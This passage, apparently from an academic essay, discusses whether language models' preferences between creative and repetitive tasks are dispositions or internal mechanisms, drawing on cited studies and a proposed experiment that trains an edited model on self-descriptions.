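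On a dispositional view, to prefer creative work is to be reliably disposed to choose it, so a change in that disposition is a real change in preference, whatever produces it. Chawla and colleagues similarly say that a model behaves "as if" it had preference orderings, and make no claim about the mechanism. Human preferences can work this way too. Someone who stops eating meat because she thinks of herself as a vegetarian, and still refuses it twenty years later, has a preference by any ordinary standard. The dispositional view also avoids the need to decide what a preference must look like inside a neural network. Gilg and colleagues' results suggest that this would be hard to decide, because removing the direction that could steer Gemma's choices hardly changed those choices.

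Those who think the internal mechanism matters can reply that a finite set of tests never covers the whole disposition. A description guides choices only when the model recognises that it applies. A model relying on the description may therefore choose differently from one that responds to features of the work itself when an unfamiliar task is creative but doesn't look it. The first model's preference might also be easier to overturn with one sentence in a prompt. Evidence about the mechanism therefore helps to predict behaviour in situations nobody has tested. Atkinson and colleagues looked for such evidence when they asked whether reports and choices depend on the same parts of an adapter. Chawla and colleagues are cautious about mechanisms, but say that evidence from a model's activations would strengthen their case for several orderings.

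Much of the disagreement disappears if both sides count untested situations as part of the disposition. A self-description that fails to guide choices on unfamiliar tasks is then a narrower preference on either view. The two sides can still disagree about two models that would behave identically in every possible situation, though for different internal reasons, and no behavioural test could settle that disagreement. A dispositional view treats the models' preferences as the same, while someone who uses "preference" to mean a particular kind of cause can say they differ. On the definition used here, a self-description that guided every choice would count as a preference.

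The editor can at least find out how much the model's choices depend on its description of itself. To do this, the editor trains a copy of the edited model on statements such as "I prefer repetitive work", with no choices between tasks in the training data. If the copy starts sorting lists in the mixed queue, the description was probably guiding the model's choices. On the dispositional view, the copy has then lost a preference it really had, even though a few sentences about itself were enough to reverse it.
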